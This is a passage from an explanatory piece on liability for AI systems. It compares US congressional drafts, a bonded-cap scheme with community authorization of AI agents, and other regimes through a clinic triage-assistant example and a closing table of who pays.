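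In Congress, the autumn 2026 proposals focus on developers. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties, such as the clinic's patient, who never bought anything from the developer, to sue developers. Easier claims would give the developer more reason to make the fix, and they need not weaken the clinic's reasons for care, because a patient can sue both. A law that makes it easier to sue the developer therefore seems safer than one that also bars suits against the clinic.

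A Senate draft from the same autumn combines a duty of care with preemption of state law. The duty's effect would depend on what courts expected of a careful developer and on who could sue. The preemption could matter more, because broad wording might displace Colorado's fault rule and California's bar on the autonomy defense, and possibly a patient's ordinary negligence claim against a clinic. Displacing that claim would give the clinic the protection of a safe harbor without any conditions. Neither proposal has become law.

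### A capped liability with a posted bond

A deployer could also gain certainty about its liability by setting money aside in advance. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a system in which the people an AI agent affects decide, one period at a time, whether it may keep running. The business that runs the agent posts a bond. The business can't lose more than the bond if the agent stays within the limits that the affected people authorized, but its liability has no cap if the agent goes outside them.

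Community members decide whether the agent runs by paying for or against it. Those who benefit from the agent pay to keep it running, and those it harms pay to stop it. The system adds the square roots of the payments on each side and squares the sum, so many small payments count for more than one large payment of the same total. If five supporters pay 4 units each and one opponent pays 36, the supporters' strength is 100 and the opponent's is 36. The agent runs, even though the opponent paid more than all the supporters together. Support also determines how much computing power the agent receives, up to a safety limit that payments cannot raise.

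The deployer's payoff is

D(π − ΛH) − Π(1 − E) − cost of posting the bond

D is 1 if the community authorized the agent and 0 if it didn't, and π is the deployer's profit from running it. Λ is the bond, and H is 1 if a trusted process finds that the agent caused harm. E is 1 if the agent stayed within its limits. If it didn't, the deployer faces Π, its full outside liability.

Hardware checks whether the agent stayed within the limits. It can record which model ran, how much computing it used and whether it called only approved tools. This solves a problem with most safe harbors, because the developer doesn't have to trust the clinic's paperwork and the clinic can easily prove its compliance. But a chip can't detect whether a nurse read a message attentively or whether a patient came to harm. Chandra and colleagues leave the question of harm to an audit or a court-like process with a right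 of appeal, and admit that the accountability half of their system depends on it.

How careful the business is depends on the size of the bond. A nurse who cuts the chance of harm by 1.5 percentage points saves a clinic with a $250,000 bond only $3,750 a year, much less than her pay. The bond has to reach about $667,000 before she is worth employing. The business also loses the whole bond for even a small harm, and loses nothing more for a second harm in the same period.

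Compensation is a more serious weakness. The bond goes only to harmed people who had paid to oppose the agent. A patient who had supported the triage assistant, or had never heard of the vote, would get none of it. The formula also leaves out the company that trained the model, so nothing in it rewards that company for a fix. Chandra and colleagues restrict the system to agents whose effects are reversible and whose community is easy to identify, such as one that allocates a city's resources. They rule out general consumer chatbots and catastrophic risks. Triage is also a poor fit, because a missed heart attack can't be reversed.

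A bond might still be useful. Suppose each clinic posted a $700,000 bond to compensate any patient it harmed, and the developer were strictly liable for the remaining $300,000 of a $1 million loss. The nurse would save the clinic $10,500 a year, slightly more than she costs. The fix would save the developer $600,000, which is also enough to justify it. This is a fixed split within the narrow range where both sides take care, and it has the advantage that the clinic's share is set aside in advance. But the 100 clinics would have to set aside $70 million between them, or pay an insurer to guarantee it, and a small clinic might reasonably decide to do without the assistant.

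### Who pays under each rule

The table assumes that the assistant was defective. "Careless" means that the clinic neglected a precaution without changing the assistant or intentionally misusing it.

| Rule | Clinic kept to the terms | Clinic was careless | Developer cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer | Developer under the federal Act, and probably the clinic for its own negligence under state law | Clinic stands in for the developer |
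| Colorado, discrimination claims only | Each company for its own fault | Both by fault, or the clinic alone if the use was unintended | Clinic pays its own share, and the patient bears the rest unless existing law provides otherwise |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Either in full if it helped to cause the harm, then divided | Either in full, with a larger final share for the clinic | Clinic, if it helped to cause the harm |
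| EU Product Liability Directive | Software company or model developer | Same, and the clinic for its own fault under national law | Any other liable manufacturer or importer, otherwise the patient |
| California negligence law with AB 316 | Developer if it was careless, otherwise nobody | Clinic, and the developer if it was careless too | A careless clinic pays all economic losses, and the patient bears part of the rest |
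| Bonded cap | Clinic, up to the bond | Clinic, up to the bond unless it broke the authorized limits | No change, because the developer owes nothing under the scheme |
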